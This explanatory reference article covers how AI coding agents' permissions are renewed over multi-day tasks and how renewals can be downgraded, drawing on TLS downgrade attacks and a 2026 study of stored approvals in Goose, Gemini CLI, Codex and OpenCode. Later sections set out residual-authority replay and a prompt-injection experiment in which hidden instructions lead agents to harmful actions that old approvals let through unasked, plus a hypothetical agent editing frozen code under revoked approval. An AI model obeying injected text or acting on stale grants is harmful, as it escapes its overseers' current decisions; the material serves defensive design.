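# Renewing an AI agent's permissions during a long task, and protecting renewal against downgrade and replay

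## What does it mean to renew an AI agent's permissions during a long task?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software tools to edit files, run programs and send requests to online services. Somebody has to permit these actions, and a grant is the record of that decision. One grant at the start is usually enough for a ten-minute task. During a task that runs for days, the grant may have to change because credentials expire, the work needs access that nobody foresaw, or the person who approved it changes their mind. Re-authorisation, or renewal for short, is any step during the task that extends, replaces, widens or narrows a grant.

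Each renewal leaves behind an older grant, which is still a genuine record of a decision. An attacker who can get a system to accept the older grant therefore doesn't need to forge one. The same mistake can happen without an attacker, when a program restarts and loads whatever grant it finds on disk.

### The agent loop and what the harness saves

The harness is the program around the model. It sends the model a description of the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to call a tool, for instance to run the test suite. The harness checks whether the agent may make that call, runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. In a long task, this loop repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

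The model typically retains nothing about the task between calls, so the harness has to save the task's state, and this saved state is the session. In an essay on agent sessions, McGuinness lists what a harness typically stores: the conversation, checkpoints that mark progress, the agent's notes, the files it is working on, its connections to tools, queues of pending jobs, and handles to sub-agents (other agents it has started). The harness can use this state to rebuild the agent after a crash or on another machine.

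McGuinness's list also includes cached credentials, which cause much of the trouble. A harness that stores a working credential with the conversation restores both when it resumes the session. It then treats the agent as both recoverable and permitted to act.

### How long agents work

Published figures on long tasks mix up the time a human expert would need, which is used to express a task's difficulty, with the time an agent actually runs.

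The best-known measurements are of task difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, times them, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly warns against reading the horizon as the period for which an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

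Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of about sixteen hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that half the attempts still fail at that length and that the tasks cover only software development. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says the model's horizon drops to about four hours at 80% success. METR calls measurements above sixteen hours unreliable with that set of tasks because it contains too few that the best models fail. The uncertainty was already large for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR estimated its horizon at twelve hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, a program can score them, and the human testers lacked the background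 knowledge of someone in the job.

METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

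Figures from inside companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks was 46% for tasks that would take a human two to four hours and 35% for those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. OpenAI describes its account as partial. Naam, who thinks benchmarks overstate the models' abilities, calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. The length of task an agent can do therefore ranges from minutes to most of a day, depending on the success rate required and how messy the work is.

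There is less evidence on how long agents can run. Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*), but this is a company's claim about its own product. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relays a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode in which its coding agent, Codex, would keep creating follow-up tasks for itself across sessions until a user put it "to sleep". OpenAI had not released the mode when the report appeared in August.

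Total elapsed time matters for permissions because a credential can expire even while the agent is idle. An agent with a modest time horizon can still have a task open for three days if it waits for reviewers and stops overnight.

### The session and the grant

A session records where an agent can resume work, while a grant records whether it is allowed to. A grant can be revoked at any moment, even though the session can still be restored. McGuinness gives a hypothetical example in which a coding agent has approval to build a login feature. A reviewer finds a risky change and freezes the branch, and somebody revokes the approval in the company's governance system, but the harness isn't notified. The next morning, without any component malfunctioning, the harness restores the session, a sub-agent finishes the job it had been retrying, and the agent updates the frozen code.

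McGuinness attributes the failure to where events happen. Restarts, changes of device and failed sub-agents happen inside the harness, which can respond to them. The harness receives no signal when a reviewer narrows the permitted work, a budget runs out or a manager leaves the company in the second week of a three-week project, unless somebody has built a channel for it. With human users the gap rarely showed, because logging out ended both the work and the permission. McGuinness argues from made-up scenarios and offers no measurements, but he is right that when software is built to survive interruptions, recovering from one does not in itself include a check that anybody still wants the work done. He proposes a separate record of the approved work, which the harness must consult before it resumes.

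A harness can also keep a task's saved state separate from its permissions by not saving the permissions. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) sets out a protocol for software development by people and agents together, in which sessions pause when the model's context fills up, when no human is available, or overnight. The saved state contains the current task, the decisions so far and a summary of the agent's memory, so that nobody has to answer the same question twice. It deliberately excludes the tokens that authorise actions. Each token covers a single dispatch, meaning one action sent for execution, and the checks that issue tokens run again after every pause because circumstances may have changed. The drawback is that these checks add work even when nothing has changed.

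A valid grant alone doesn't make it safe for an agent to resume after a crash. Suppose the agent sent a request just before the crash and never saw the reply. *Permission to Retry* (2026) distinguishes three things the program then needs to establish: whether it currently has authority to send a new request, whether the earlier request could still take effect, and whether there is lasting evidence that would let it treat the matter as settled. A valid grant establishes only the first. The paper's experiments used synthetic approvals on local test systems with no live model, so they demonstrate a logical gap but don't estimate how often real agents encounter it.

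### A release over three days

For example, an agent might be preparing a new version of a software product. It works in the repository, the shared store of the product's code. The code includes database migrations, which are scripts that change the structure of a live database and can be hard to undo. When the code is ready for trial, the agent has to push (upload) it to a staging branch, which the team uses to run a test copy of the product.

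| Time | Event | What the agent may do from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The developer clicks to approve grant 1 | Edit the repository and run tests |
| Monday 15:00 | The developer confirms grant 2 with a passkey | The same, and push to the staging branch |
| Tuesday 10:00 | A reviewer withdraws edits to database migrations, which makes grant 3 | Edit everything except migrations, run tests, push to the staging branch |
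| Wednesday 09:00 | The session resumes after a break | Whatever grant 3 permits |

A passkey is a cryptographic key on the developer's own device, which she unlocks with a fingerprint or a code. Using it is much stronger evidence than a click is that she herself was there and agreed. A grant's assurance is the strength of the confirmation behind it.

On Wednesday morning grant 3 is in force, but grant 2 is the widest of the three and has a passkey confirmation attached. A program that selected the grant with the most permissions or the most convincing proof of consent could pick grant 2 and restore the agent's permission to run migrations. To choose correctly, the program must be able to determine the order of the grants and verify that it has seen the latest.

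### Approval rules, OAuth tokens and capabilities

Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command and offer to remember the answer. The answer becomes an approval rule in a file, which the harness checks the next time. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines the source code of eight such agents to find out what these rules contain. Goose keeps its rules in a file called permission.yaml and identifies them by tool. In another example, the user approves a particular use of chmod, a command that changes who may read, alter or run a file. The program stores a rule that contains only the command's name and omits the rest of what the user approved.

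A single command can also add many permission rules at once. *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8*, by thezvi, lists one such command among the additions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It scans past sessions for common, safe commands that repeatedly triggered a permission check and adds them to the permissions list. This saves the user many interruptions by replacing separate answers with a standing permission.

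An OAuth token is a grant that an outside service can check. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person authorise a program to act for her on a service without giving it her password. She approves the program's access at an authorisation server, which issues the program an access token. The program sends this token to the service with every request. Access tokens are usually short-lived, so the authorisation server can also issue a longer-lasting refresh token, which the program exchanges for new access tokens without having to call the user back each time. A token's scope is the named set of permissions it carries, for example to read a repository but not write to it.

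A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. An open file in an operating system works in roughly the same way. The program holds a handle that lets it write to one file but gives it no access to any other. In a system built on capabilities, the release agent would receive a reference to the staging branch on Monday afternoon, and before then it would have no way to address a push. The holder of a capability can also derive a weaker one from it, such as a read-only reference, which is called attenuation.

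A different party enforces each of these forms, and a change of permission has to reach that party. The harness enforces approval rules, so a rule restricts only actions that pass through the harness. The service enforces an OAuth token, independently of the harness. With capabilities, the system that hands out the references controls what a holder can do with them. A single push on Monday afternoon may depend on both a local rule that lets the push command run and a token that the repository's host accepts. If the developer later deletes the rule, the token still works for any program that has a copy of it.

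### Four older ideas from computer security

That last danger exists because most OAuth access tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them. If Monday's token ends up in a log file, a stranger who reads the log can push to the staging branch until the token expires or somebody revokes it.

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its current job. Over three days the job changes, so an agent can follow this principle only if its permissions change too. Help Net Security's *Your IAM was built for humans, AI agents don't care* takes this to its limit by recommending a token for each specific action, with authority that ends once the task is complete. The article is an opinion piece that closes by promoting a product from the company Curity. It doesn't mention that an agent with shorter and narrower grants has to renew them more often, and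 that each renewal is another chance for error.

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Agents are prone to this because they act on text from many sources. If an outsider posts a bug report containing an instruction to push a certain change, and the agent obeys, the repository's host receives a valid token from an authorised agent and cannot determine whose instruction the agent followed.

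Time-of-check to time-of-use flaws arise when a program checks a condition and acts on the result after the condition has changed. The interval between the check and the action is often a fraction of a second in ordinary software, but with an agent it can be a night or more. Suppose the harness checks at 09:55 on Tuesday that the agent may edit migrations, then queues the edit. The reviewer withdraws that permission at 10:00, and the edit reaches the front of the queue at 10:10. If the harness relies on the 09:55 check, which was correct at the time, it will apply an edit that the agent no longer has permission to make.

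### The events that call for renewal

The simplest occasion for renewal is when an access token expires during the task and the program exchanges its refresh token for a new access token. This can happen without a person's involvement, so it does not imply consent. McGuinness observes that a refresh brings the token's issuer back into the process, whether or not the issuer checks anything. A new token on Tuesday evening shows that the issuer was willing to issue it, but not that the developer still wants the release.

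On Monday at 15:00, the agent had finished its edits and needed wider permission to push them. Such a request is a step-up, which is a demand during a session for wider permission or for stronger or fresher proof that the user is present. The start of a new phase also calls for renewal, even if the agent requests nothing new, because the permissions that suited editing may be wider than testing alone requires. A tool can change after the developer approves it. If an update lets the test runner upload files, its name stays the same but her approval no longer describes what the agent can do.

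Handing work to a sub-agent is a form of renewal, but many systems don't perform it as a separate step. The sub-agent starts inside the parent's session, with access to the parent's files, tool connections and cached credentials. It inherits this authority without the involvement of an issuer, which, as McGuinness notes, an OAuth token exchange requires. If the release agent starts a helper on Monday evening to repair a failing test, the helper only needs to edit a few files and run the tests, but it may well also inherit the right to push. If the reviewer then narrows the parent's permission on Tuesday, a helper with its own copy of the older grant can keep working under it.

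Several of these occasions coincide when an agent resumes after a break. By Wednesday at 09:00, the access token has probably expired, a tool may have changed overnight, and the reviewer's decision is 23 hours old. A harness that resumes whenever its saved state is intact may act on permission that has ended and leave a log that looks normal. A harness that first checks the current grant will sometimes halt legitimate work because it cannot reach the system that can confirm the grant. McGuinness prefers the halt because people notice it and can adjust the system. If the harness restores Monday's session and accepts grant 2 with it, the agent can edit migrations again even though current policy forbids it. Security engineers call this kind of fallback to weaker protection a downgrade.

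## What is a downgrade attack on a renewal?

In security engineering, a downgrade lowers the level of protection, and a downgrade attack often leaves the agent with more authority than before. The reviewer's decision on Tuesday was a downgrade only in the everyday sense of taking a permission away. It may delay the release, but it doesn't let the agent do anything new. Restoring one of Monday's grants on Wednesday would be a downgrade in the security sense.

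### The definition in network protocols

Before two computers can communicate privately, they have to agree on a protocol version and a set of cryptographic algorithms. Most software supports several, so that operators can switch one off when somebody breaks it. The computers agree in their first few messages, often before they share a secret, and an attacker on the network may be able to alter those messages. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) defines a downgrade attack as a network attacker forcing the two sides to use a weaker combination than they would normally have negotiated.

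Their opening example is a protocol in which Alice sends Bob a list of the mathematical groups she can use for a key exchange, some strong and some weak. Bob picks one and signs his choice. An attacker between them deletes the strong groups from the list. Bob picks a weak group because he sees no others, and Alice accepts it because it was on her list and Bob's signature is genuine. The attacker then breaks the weak exchange and obtains the keys. The attack works because Bob signed his choice but not the list he chose from. The protocol becomes secure against this attack if Alice signs her proposal and Bob signs both the proposal and his choice.

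The formal definition starts from each side's configuration, which is the set of options it accepts and its order of preference. A function called Nego takes the two configurations and returns the combination, or mode, that the two sides would reach with no attacker present. A completed session between them is downgraded if

$$\text{mode} \neq \text{Nego}(\text{configuration}_A, \text{configuration}_B)$$

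and the configurations are among those for which the protocol is supposed to give protection. That condition is necessary because no cryptographic technique can keep two parties out of a completely broken mode that both of them still accept. Protection must also depend only on the configurations and the honesty of long-term keys, because an attacker may be influencing the negotiation itself.

A side must also never end up in a mode it has disabled. The FREAK attack exploited TLS clients that didn't offer the old, deliberately weakened "export" algorithms but still accepted export-strength keys if a server sent them. A harness could have the same flaw if it stopped offering users an "always allow" button but still obeyed any "always allow" rule it found in an old file.

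### The renegotiation attack of 2009

This definition covers a single negotiation. The closest precedent for a renewal is an attack on a second negotiation in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which a client (such as a browser) and a server agree on algorithms and derive shared keys. The server normally proves its identity with a certificate, and the client can too. Up to version 1.2, either side could also start a new handshake inside an open connection, which is called renegotiation.

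Marsh Ray discovered that nothing in the cryptography tied the new handshake to the old one. Rescorla, Ray and colleagues (2010), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension*, describe how an attacker who can intercept a client's connection takes advantage of this:

1. The attacker opens his own connection to the server and completes a handshake.
2. He sends the beginning of a request.
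3. He forwards the client's handshake to the server through his own connection. The client is making its first handshake, but the server handles it as a renegotiation.
4. The client sends its data. The server appends the data to what the attacker sent and attributes all of it to the client.

The attacker can't read anything the client sends after its handshake, but he doesn't need to, because the server already treats his text as the client's. On a website that recognises users by cookies, the client's cookie may validate a request that the attacker wrote.

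This isn't strictly a downgrade under the 2016 definition, since the algorithms can remain just as strong. It matters here because it attaches a genuine proof of identity to the wrong history, and the release agent could have the same fault on Monday at 15:00. If the harness doesn't tie the developer's passkey confirmation to one particular push, the confirmation approves whatever is waiting in the session, which could include a change that a stranger requested in a bug report.

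The repair, published as RFC 5746 in the internet standards series, reuses a value that TLS already computed. At the end of a handshake, each side sends a short code derived from the handshake's messages and the new secret. Under the repair, both sides save these codes and must include them in any renegotiation. In a first handshake, the field for them is empty. During the attack, the client leaves the field empty because this is its first handshake. The server compares the empty field with the code it saved from the attacker's handshake, finds a mismatch and aborts.

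This works only if both sides have the update. When a server omits the new field from its reply, the client can't tell whether the server is old but harmless or an attack is under way. Rescorla and colleagues acknowledge that no client behaviour could both guarantee security and achieve maximum compatibility during the transition. An agent platform has the same problem if it adds a check to new grants but still accepts grants in the old format.

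### How the triple handshake defeated the repair

RFC 5746 relied on different connections having different saved codes. In 2014, *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters* presented attacks that bypassed the RFC's protection by exploiting resumption, a shortened handshake that reuses the secret from an earlier session and omits the certificates.

The attack requires the client to connect to a malicious server, which is easy to arrange on the web because a page can load content from anywhere (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2015, *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension*).

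1. In the first handshake, the malicious server connects to an honest server at the same time and relays the random numbers that each side contributes. It gives the client its own certificate, decrypts the secret that the client sends back, and re-encrypts it for the honest server. Both connections now have the same master secret, the value from which TLS derives the keys. The closing codes still differ because the certificates differ.
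2. The client later resumes its session. The malicious server resumes its own session with the honest server and passes the messages along unchanged. The shortened handshake depends only on the master secret and doesn't mention anybody's identity, so the messages and closing codes are identical on both connections.
3. In a renegotiation, the client proves its identity with a certificate. The client and the honest server compare the codes saved from the previous handshake, and these match. The honest server then attributes the attacker's earlier data to the client.

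Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, wrote on his blog, ImperialViolet (2014), that the cause was that "the TLS handshake hashes in too little information, and always has." He also told people not to panic. The Register (2014) quotes him as saying the attack affected only sites that combine client certificates with renegotiation, and protocols that depend on channel binding, which ties a login to one particular TLS connection. The third step also required the client to accept a changed server certificate between handshakes, which some browsers did at the time.

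The 2015 standard, RFC 7627, changed how TLS computes the master secret:

| | Inputs to the master secret |
|---|---|
| Before | The secret from the key exchange and the two sides' random numbers |
| After | The secret from the key exchange and a hash of the handshake messages so far, including the certificates |

A hash is a short digest that changes if anything in its input changes. When that input includes the certificates, the malicious server's substitution produces two different master secrets, so the attack fails at its first step.

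The standard also requires the server to abort if the original session used the new computation and the request to resume it doesn't. Bhargavan and colleagues acknowledge that continuing might be safe, but they recommend aborting because the mismatch probably indicates a misconfiguration. If the original session didn't use the new computation but the request does, the server must not resume the session and should perform a full handshake instead. If a developer had approved a grant with a click, an equivalent rule for agents would prevent the harness from restoring it as if she had used a passkey, and would require the harness to ask her again.

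Tying a renewal to an identifier only helps if no other context has the same identifier. If a harness ties each grant to a session number but copies that number whenever it restores a checkpoint or starts a sub-agent, a check of that number would succeed for every copy.

### What TLS 1.3 changed

TLS 1.3 builds these repairs into the protocol. Its current specification is Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*. According to the IETF's announcement, *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), the specification is dated July 2026 and makes RFC 7627 obsolete, among other documents.

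Both sides now maintain a transcript hash, which is a hash of all the handshake messages in order:

$$\text{Transcript-Hash}(M_1, \dots, M_n) = \text{Hash}(M_1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, M_n)$$

The bars mean that TLS joins the messages end to end. When a server proves its identity with a certificate, it signs this hash, which covers the client's offer as well as the server's choice. An attacker who shortens the offer, as in the example of Alice and Bob, therefore causes a mismatch that the client detects.

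The transcript hash can't help if the attacker pushes both sides back to TLS 1.2, where older rules apply. In 2016, Bhargavan and colleagues found that an early draft of TLS 1.3 had this weakness even though servers had to sign the transcript, and they worked with the standard's designers on countermeasures. In the final protocol, a server that supports TLS 1.3 but settles on version 1.2 marks the downgrade by ending its random number with eight fixed bytes, the first seven of which spell "DOWNGRD" in ASCII. A client that supports TLS 1.3 must abort if it finds this marker, because the two should have agreed on 1.3. If the key exchange uses temporary keys, the server signs the random numbers, so an attacker can't remove the marker without detection. The older static RSA key exchange has no such signature, so the marker gives no protection there.

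TLS 1.3 removes renegotiation. If a client tries to start another handshake on an open connection, the server must close the connection. TLS 1.3 still allows resumption, but in a stricter form, with a key derived from the original handshake that ties the new connection to the old one. The ticket a client needs to resume is valid for at most seven days.

A server can still request the client's certificate after the handshake, and the client's answer is tied to the original handshake but not to its other later answers. Agent grants need a stronger link, because if grants 2 and 3 each pointed only to grant 1, a program could confirm that both belonged to the release but could not tell which came last.

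### A test for a downgraded renewal

The same idea gives a test for agents. A renewal is downgraded if it ends in any of these ways:

- with authority that current policy does not allow;
- with less assurance than policy requires for that authority;
- without a binding that policy requires, where a binding is a check that makes a grant valid only with a stated key, task, resource, content or earlier grant.

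"Current" means current when the renewal finishes. If the reviewer narrows the policy an hour later, the renewal was still sound, and the problem is getting that decision to a running agent. A renewal can be downgraded by accident, for example when a harness crashes and reloads an old file. It is a downgrade attack only if somebody causes the downgrade on purpose.

The TLS definition requires the exact mode that the parties would have reached without interference. The test for agents sets only a minimum for protection and a maximum for authority, because an honest renewal can grant the agent less authority than it asked for. For example, a developer can refuse a request to push without weakening any protection.

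Suppose that on Wednesday the release team's policy permits what grant 3 permits. The policy also requires that the developer must have confirmed any permission to push with a passkey, and that the access token must work only with a key held by the harness. Grant 3 meets these requirements, since it carries over the permission to push along with Monday's passkey confirmation.

| What the renewal on Wednesday produces | Result |
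|---|---|
| Grant 3, with a token tied to the harness's key | Sound |
| Grant 2, restored from Monday's session | Downgraded, because it allows edits to migrations |
| Grant 1, restored from Monday's session | Downgraded, for the same reason |
| A new grant with grant 3's permissions, approved with a click | Downgraded, because pushing needs a passkey |
| Grant 3, with a token that works for anyone who holds it | Downgraded, because the tie to the key is missing |
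| Permission to run tests and nothing else | Sound, although the agent can't finish the release |

Grant 1 would be an unsafe fallback because it predates the reviewer's decision and covers the whole repository, including the migrations. A cautious engineer might still think it safe because it is the oldest grant, is supported only by a click, and doesn't permit pushing. Neither grant 1 nor grant 3 is narrower than the other, so a rule to "fall back to the smaller grant" doesn't determine which one to use. A safe fallback would include only the permissions that both grants contain, which are to run tests and to edit everything except the migrations.

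Grant 3 could also cause trouble if the system records a single assurance level for the whole grant. If the reviewer made Tuesday's change with a click, that record would show only "click" and omit the passkey confirmation of the permission to push. The harness would then either refuse a legitimate push or, worse, go back to grant 2 because its assurance appears stronger. Recording assurance separately for each permission avoids this.

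### Four routes to a downgraded renewal

A renewal can fail the test in at least four ways. The grouping is original to this reference and separates failures that need different defences.

One form of the attack is to replay an older grant. Somebody presents grant 2 on Wednesday, perhaps copied from a log file, and the program that checks it finds a genuine signature and an expiry date that hasn't passed. The program needs a way to detect that grant 3 has replaced it. It could use a list of withdrawn grants or an epoch, which is a counter that goes up whenever permissions change. If the reviewer's decision raised the counter from 2 to 3, the program could refuse anything marked 2.

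Rolling back saved state can defeat that defence. If the harness keeps the counter in the same saved state as the grants, restoring Monday's copy sets the counter back to 2 and erases the evidence that grant 3 existed, so grant 2 passes every check. Unlike replay, which presents an old grant to a program with up-to-date records, rollback makes the records old too. At least one record of the latest decision therefore has to be stored where restoring the session doesn't affect it.

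Third, renewal may require a weaker check than the first grant did. The developer uses a passkey on Monday, but on Wednesday the harness accepts a click on "continue" or obtains a new token without involving anyone. The 2016 analysis by Bhargavan and colleagues mentions a similar possibility in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, where an attacker may be able to switch a login from a cryptographic key to a password. Their proof of SSH's security applies only to servers that require the key.

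A lighter check isn't always a downgrade. TLS 1.3 resumption omits the certificate, which is acceptable because the standard permits it, the new connection is tied to the original one, and the ticket expires. The danger is greater when a lighter check replaces a stronger one that has failed. Rescorla advises against clients retrying failed connections with older versions of TLS, because an attacker can cause the failure. Similarly, if a harness accepts a click whenever the passkey service is unreachable, an attacker can force the weaker check by making the service unreachable. Tying the grant to its context wouldn't prevent this, because the policy itself accepts the click. The team would have to remove the fallback or limit it to permissions for which a click is enough.

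Finally, a system can lose context when it stores an approval, as with the chmod rule that keeps only the command's name. The stored rule covers more than the user agreed to, so the harness can later run a different chmod command that she never considered, without asking her. This can happen even if nobody steals an old grant or restores an old session. Langley's diagnosis of TLS fits this case closely, because the record contains too little of the situation that produced it. Keeping copies secret and numbering grants don't help, because the rule may be current and held by the right party.

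An attack can combine these routes. For example, a rollback might restore a rule that had already lost its context, and a weak renewal check might then give the rule a new expiry date.

"Downgrade" comes here from protocol security. Work on agents has its own terms for closely related problems. *When Consent Outlives Context*, which used stored approvals to attack coding agents, calls its method "residual-authority replay" and compares the flaw to a time-of-check to time-of-use error. It also cites other work from 2026 on "lingering authority" and on stale security state. These terms focus on permission that lasts too long. "Downgrade" also covers a new grant that rests on a weaker check than policy requires.

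### Where the comparison with TLS breaks down

The TLS standard lists the possible handshake messages and their order, and a peer that receives one out of order must abort. Both sides can therefore hash the entire handshake and expect the same result. An agent's context has no such limits. It includes files, web pages, tool output and messages from colleagues, and it changes with every step. If the harness tied a grant to a hash of all this, the first test run would invalidate the grant. If it tied the grant to very little, it would repeat TLS's original mistake. Somebody has to decide which parts of the context matter, such as the repository, branch, exact command or tool version, and the answer varies with the task.

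Strangers write part of that context. In the TLS examples, the attackers interfere from outside or run a malicious server, while the honest client and server still follow the protocol. An agent, however, can become a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its permissions, even when its grant passes the whole test. For example, hashing a bug report proves that the report hasn't changed since the developer approved the task, but not that its instructions are harmless.

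The right outcome is also harder to establish for an agent. In TLS, the two configurations are fixed before the session starts, and anyone who has them can compute the correct mode. The release agent's policy changed on Tuesday because of a reviewer who took no part in Monday's approvals. Much of what the developer wanted may never have been written into a policy, and comparing a renewal with the policy can't detect a departure from wishes that nobody recorded. The TLS requirement that protection should not depend on the negotiation itself still applies. For agents, it means that the harness should read the policy from a source that neither the agent nor the text it processes can change. If the harness instead asks the model whether the reviewer's restriction still applies, anyone who can put text in the model's context can influence the answer.

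## Can an approval given for one task be reused in a later one?

Several widely used coding agents apply their saved approval rules to later tasks. The most detailed study of the consequences is *When Consent Outlives Context*, a September 2026 preprint by Zhihao Zhang and colleagues. They worked out how eight agents store approvals, measured how quickly stored approvals accumulate, and tested whether an attacker can exploit them. Their attack, residual-authority replay, uses permission that still works after the task or context that justified it has ended.

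Agents have good reason to remember approvals. The release agent might ask its developer hundreds of questions in three days, and an agent that runs on a schedule may have nobody to ask.

### What coding agents keep of an approval

The researchers read each program's source code backwards, from the check that determines whether it prompts the user to the code that saved an earlier answer, and tracked which details of the approved action the program kept or discarded. They then checked their reading on the real programs by creating a rule through the normal approval prompt, changing one detail of the action at a time, and recording whether the program prompted the user again.

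Four of the eight agents save permissions that later tasks can reuse. Suppose that on Monday the developer approves the command `python3 run_tests.py --fast` and tells the agent not to ask again. The command is invented, but the rules follow the study's findings.

| Agent | What it keeps | What can then run without a question |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool's name, "shell" | Any command at all |
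| Gemini CLI | The command root, `python3` | Any Python program |
| Codex | An argument prefix, such as `python3 run_tests.py` | That script, with any further arguments |
| OpenCode | The exact command | The same command, in the same project |

If the release agent ran in Goose, this one answer would also cover a push to the staging branch, which the developer meant to confirm separately with a passkey. It would let the agent edit migration files from the command line too, even though the reviewer forbade that on Tuesday.

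Codex's rules vary in breadth. One rule in the study keeps only `python3`, so it is as broad as Gemini CLI's. According to OpenAI's *Rules* documentation, Codex may suggest a prefix, and users should review it carefully before accepting it.

Of the other four agents, Cline and Continue rely on general settings, OpenHands remembers an approval only within one conversation, and Aider stores refusals. These findings apply to particular editions. The researchers examined Continue's VS Code extension, whereas Continue's *Tool Permissions* describes a command-line version that saves "don't ask again" answers to a file. Claude Code, which wasn't among the eight, limits some saved approvals to the repository where they were given. According to Anthropic's documentation, a saved approval for `npm test` applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository, while permission to edit files ends with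 the session.

Codex keeps its saved rules in the user's home folder, so an approval from one project also works in the next. A saved approval also lets a command run outside the sandbox, the restricted environment that normally limits which files Codex's commands can touch. When the researchers tried to write a harmless file outside the project folder, the sandbox blocked the write, but the mode that Codex selects after it finds a matching rule permitted it. They tested these steps separately and did not carry out a complete attack through Codex's interface. They reported the problem to OpenAI before publication. OpenAI documents both behaviours, so they look like design choices rather than malfunctions.

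Gemini CLI limits where a saved approval applies, based on the approval mode in which the user gave it. Google's *Policy engine* lists four modes, from a read-only planning mode to one called "yolo", which approves everything. If the user selects "Allow for all future sessions" in the default mode, the approval applies in that mode and in looser ones, but not in planning mode, the strictest. This doesn't prevent the agent from reusing the approval in another task or project if the mode is the same or looser.

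Codex and Gemini CLI also try to stop an agent from hiding a dangerous command behind an approved one. Codex splits a simple chain of commands into its parts and checks each part, so permission to run the first doesn't extend to the second. Gemini CLI asks again by default if a command redirects its output, even when a rule allows the command. These checks examine only the command's text, so they don't help if the text stays the same but something the command depends on changes.

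Users can limit reuse themselves. goose's *Managing Tool Permissions* suggests one set of permissions for development and another for writing documentation, with code editing disabled in the second. This works only if the user remembers to change the settings for each new task.

### How quickly stored approvals add up

To compare the four designs, the researchers defined a measure called conditional history exposure, or CHE:

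$$\text{CHE}(h) = \Pr\left[\,M(G_h, a) = \text{allow} \;\middle|\; M(G_0, a) \neq \text{allow}\,\right]$$

Here $a$ is an action in a later task, $G_h$ is the set of approvals saved after $h$ earlier tasks, $G_0$ is the empty set, and $M$ is the program's decision. CHE is the share of actions that would have needed a fresh approval at the start but run without one after $h$ tasks. It leaves out actions that the program always permits.

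The researchers calculated it by building up approvals on some harmless tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs for agents, and testing those approvals on actions from other tasks. Goose reached 1.00 after one task. Gemini CLI rose from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two and 0.84 after 64. After 64 tasks, Codex reached only 0.12 and OpenCode 0.11.

Goose's result is unsurprising, because command-line jobs use the shell and one approval of the shell covers them all. The similar results for Codex and OpenCode are more surprising, since a prefix rule permits more than an exact command. The researchers conclude that exposure also depends on how much earlier and later tasks have in common. Terminal-Bench's jobs are quite varied, whereas a developer who works in one repository for months probably repeats many commands, so her exposure with Codex or OpenCode could be higher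 than these figures.

CHE measures convenience as well as risk, because each action it counts is one the user no longer has to approve. After 64 tasks, a Codex user would still face 88% of the original approval questions, and she may stop reading them carefully.

### How an attacker can use them

In the study's attack, the user herself approves every grant, and the program stores and checks its rules as designed. The attacker chooses a harmful action and works out which saved rule would allow it. The user may already have approved that rule during ordinary work, or the attacker may influence a harmless task so that she has a legitimate reason to approve it. Later, the attacker supplies text or files that lead the agent to the harmful action, and the program allows it under the old rule without asking her.

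The researchers' definition of a successful replay rules out attacks that would have worked anyway:

$$S_{\text{replay}} = W\,(1 - Q)\,H$$

Each term is 0 or 1. $W$ is 1 if, without the old approval, the program would have asked about the action, and the researchers can trace the permission to that approval. $Q$ is 1 if the program asks for a new approval during the attack. $H$ is 1 if the intended harm occurs. The result is 1 only if the old approval kept the program from asking and the attack then caused the intended harm.

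### The controlled experiment with 508 attacks

The larger of the study's two attack experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email. AgentDojo places agents in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. Each of the 508 cases combines an ordinary user task with a hidden instruction to do something harmful.

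The researchers put a permission layer around AgentDojo's tools rather than using a real coding agent. They modelled the layer's rules on those they had found in the products. The agent could read freely but needed permission for any action with side effects, such as sending a message. It always had the permissions its current task required, and in one condition it also kept permissions from up to 64 earlier, harmless tasks. If a permission was missing, the layer blocked the action and sent the model a fixed message.

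The earlier tasks came from a random sequence fixed in advance, and nobody checked whether they would help the attack. The experiment therefore measures accidental overlap between ordinary approvals and harmful actions. An attacker who could influence the earlier tasks might need far fewer of them.

The researchers split the success rate into three parts:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{attempt}) \times \Pr(\text{silent execution} \mid \text{attempt}) \times \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{silent execution})$$

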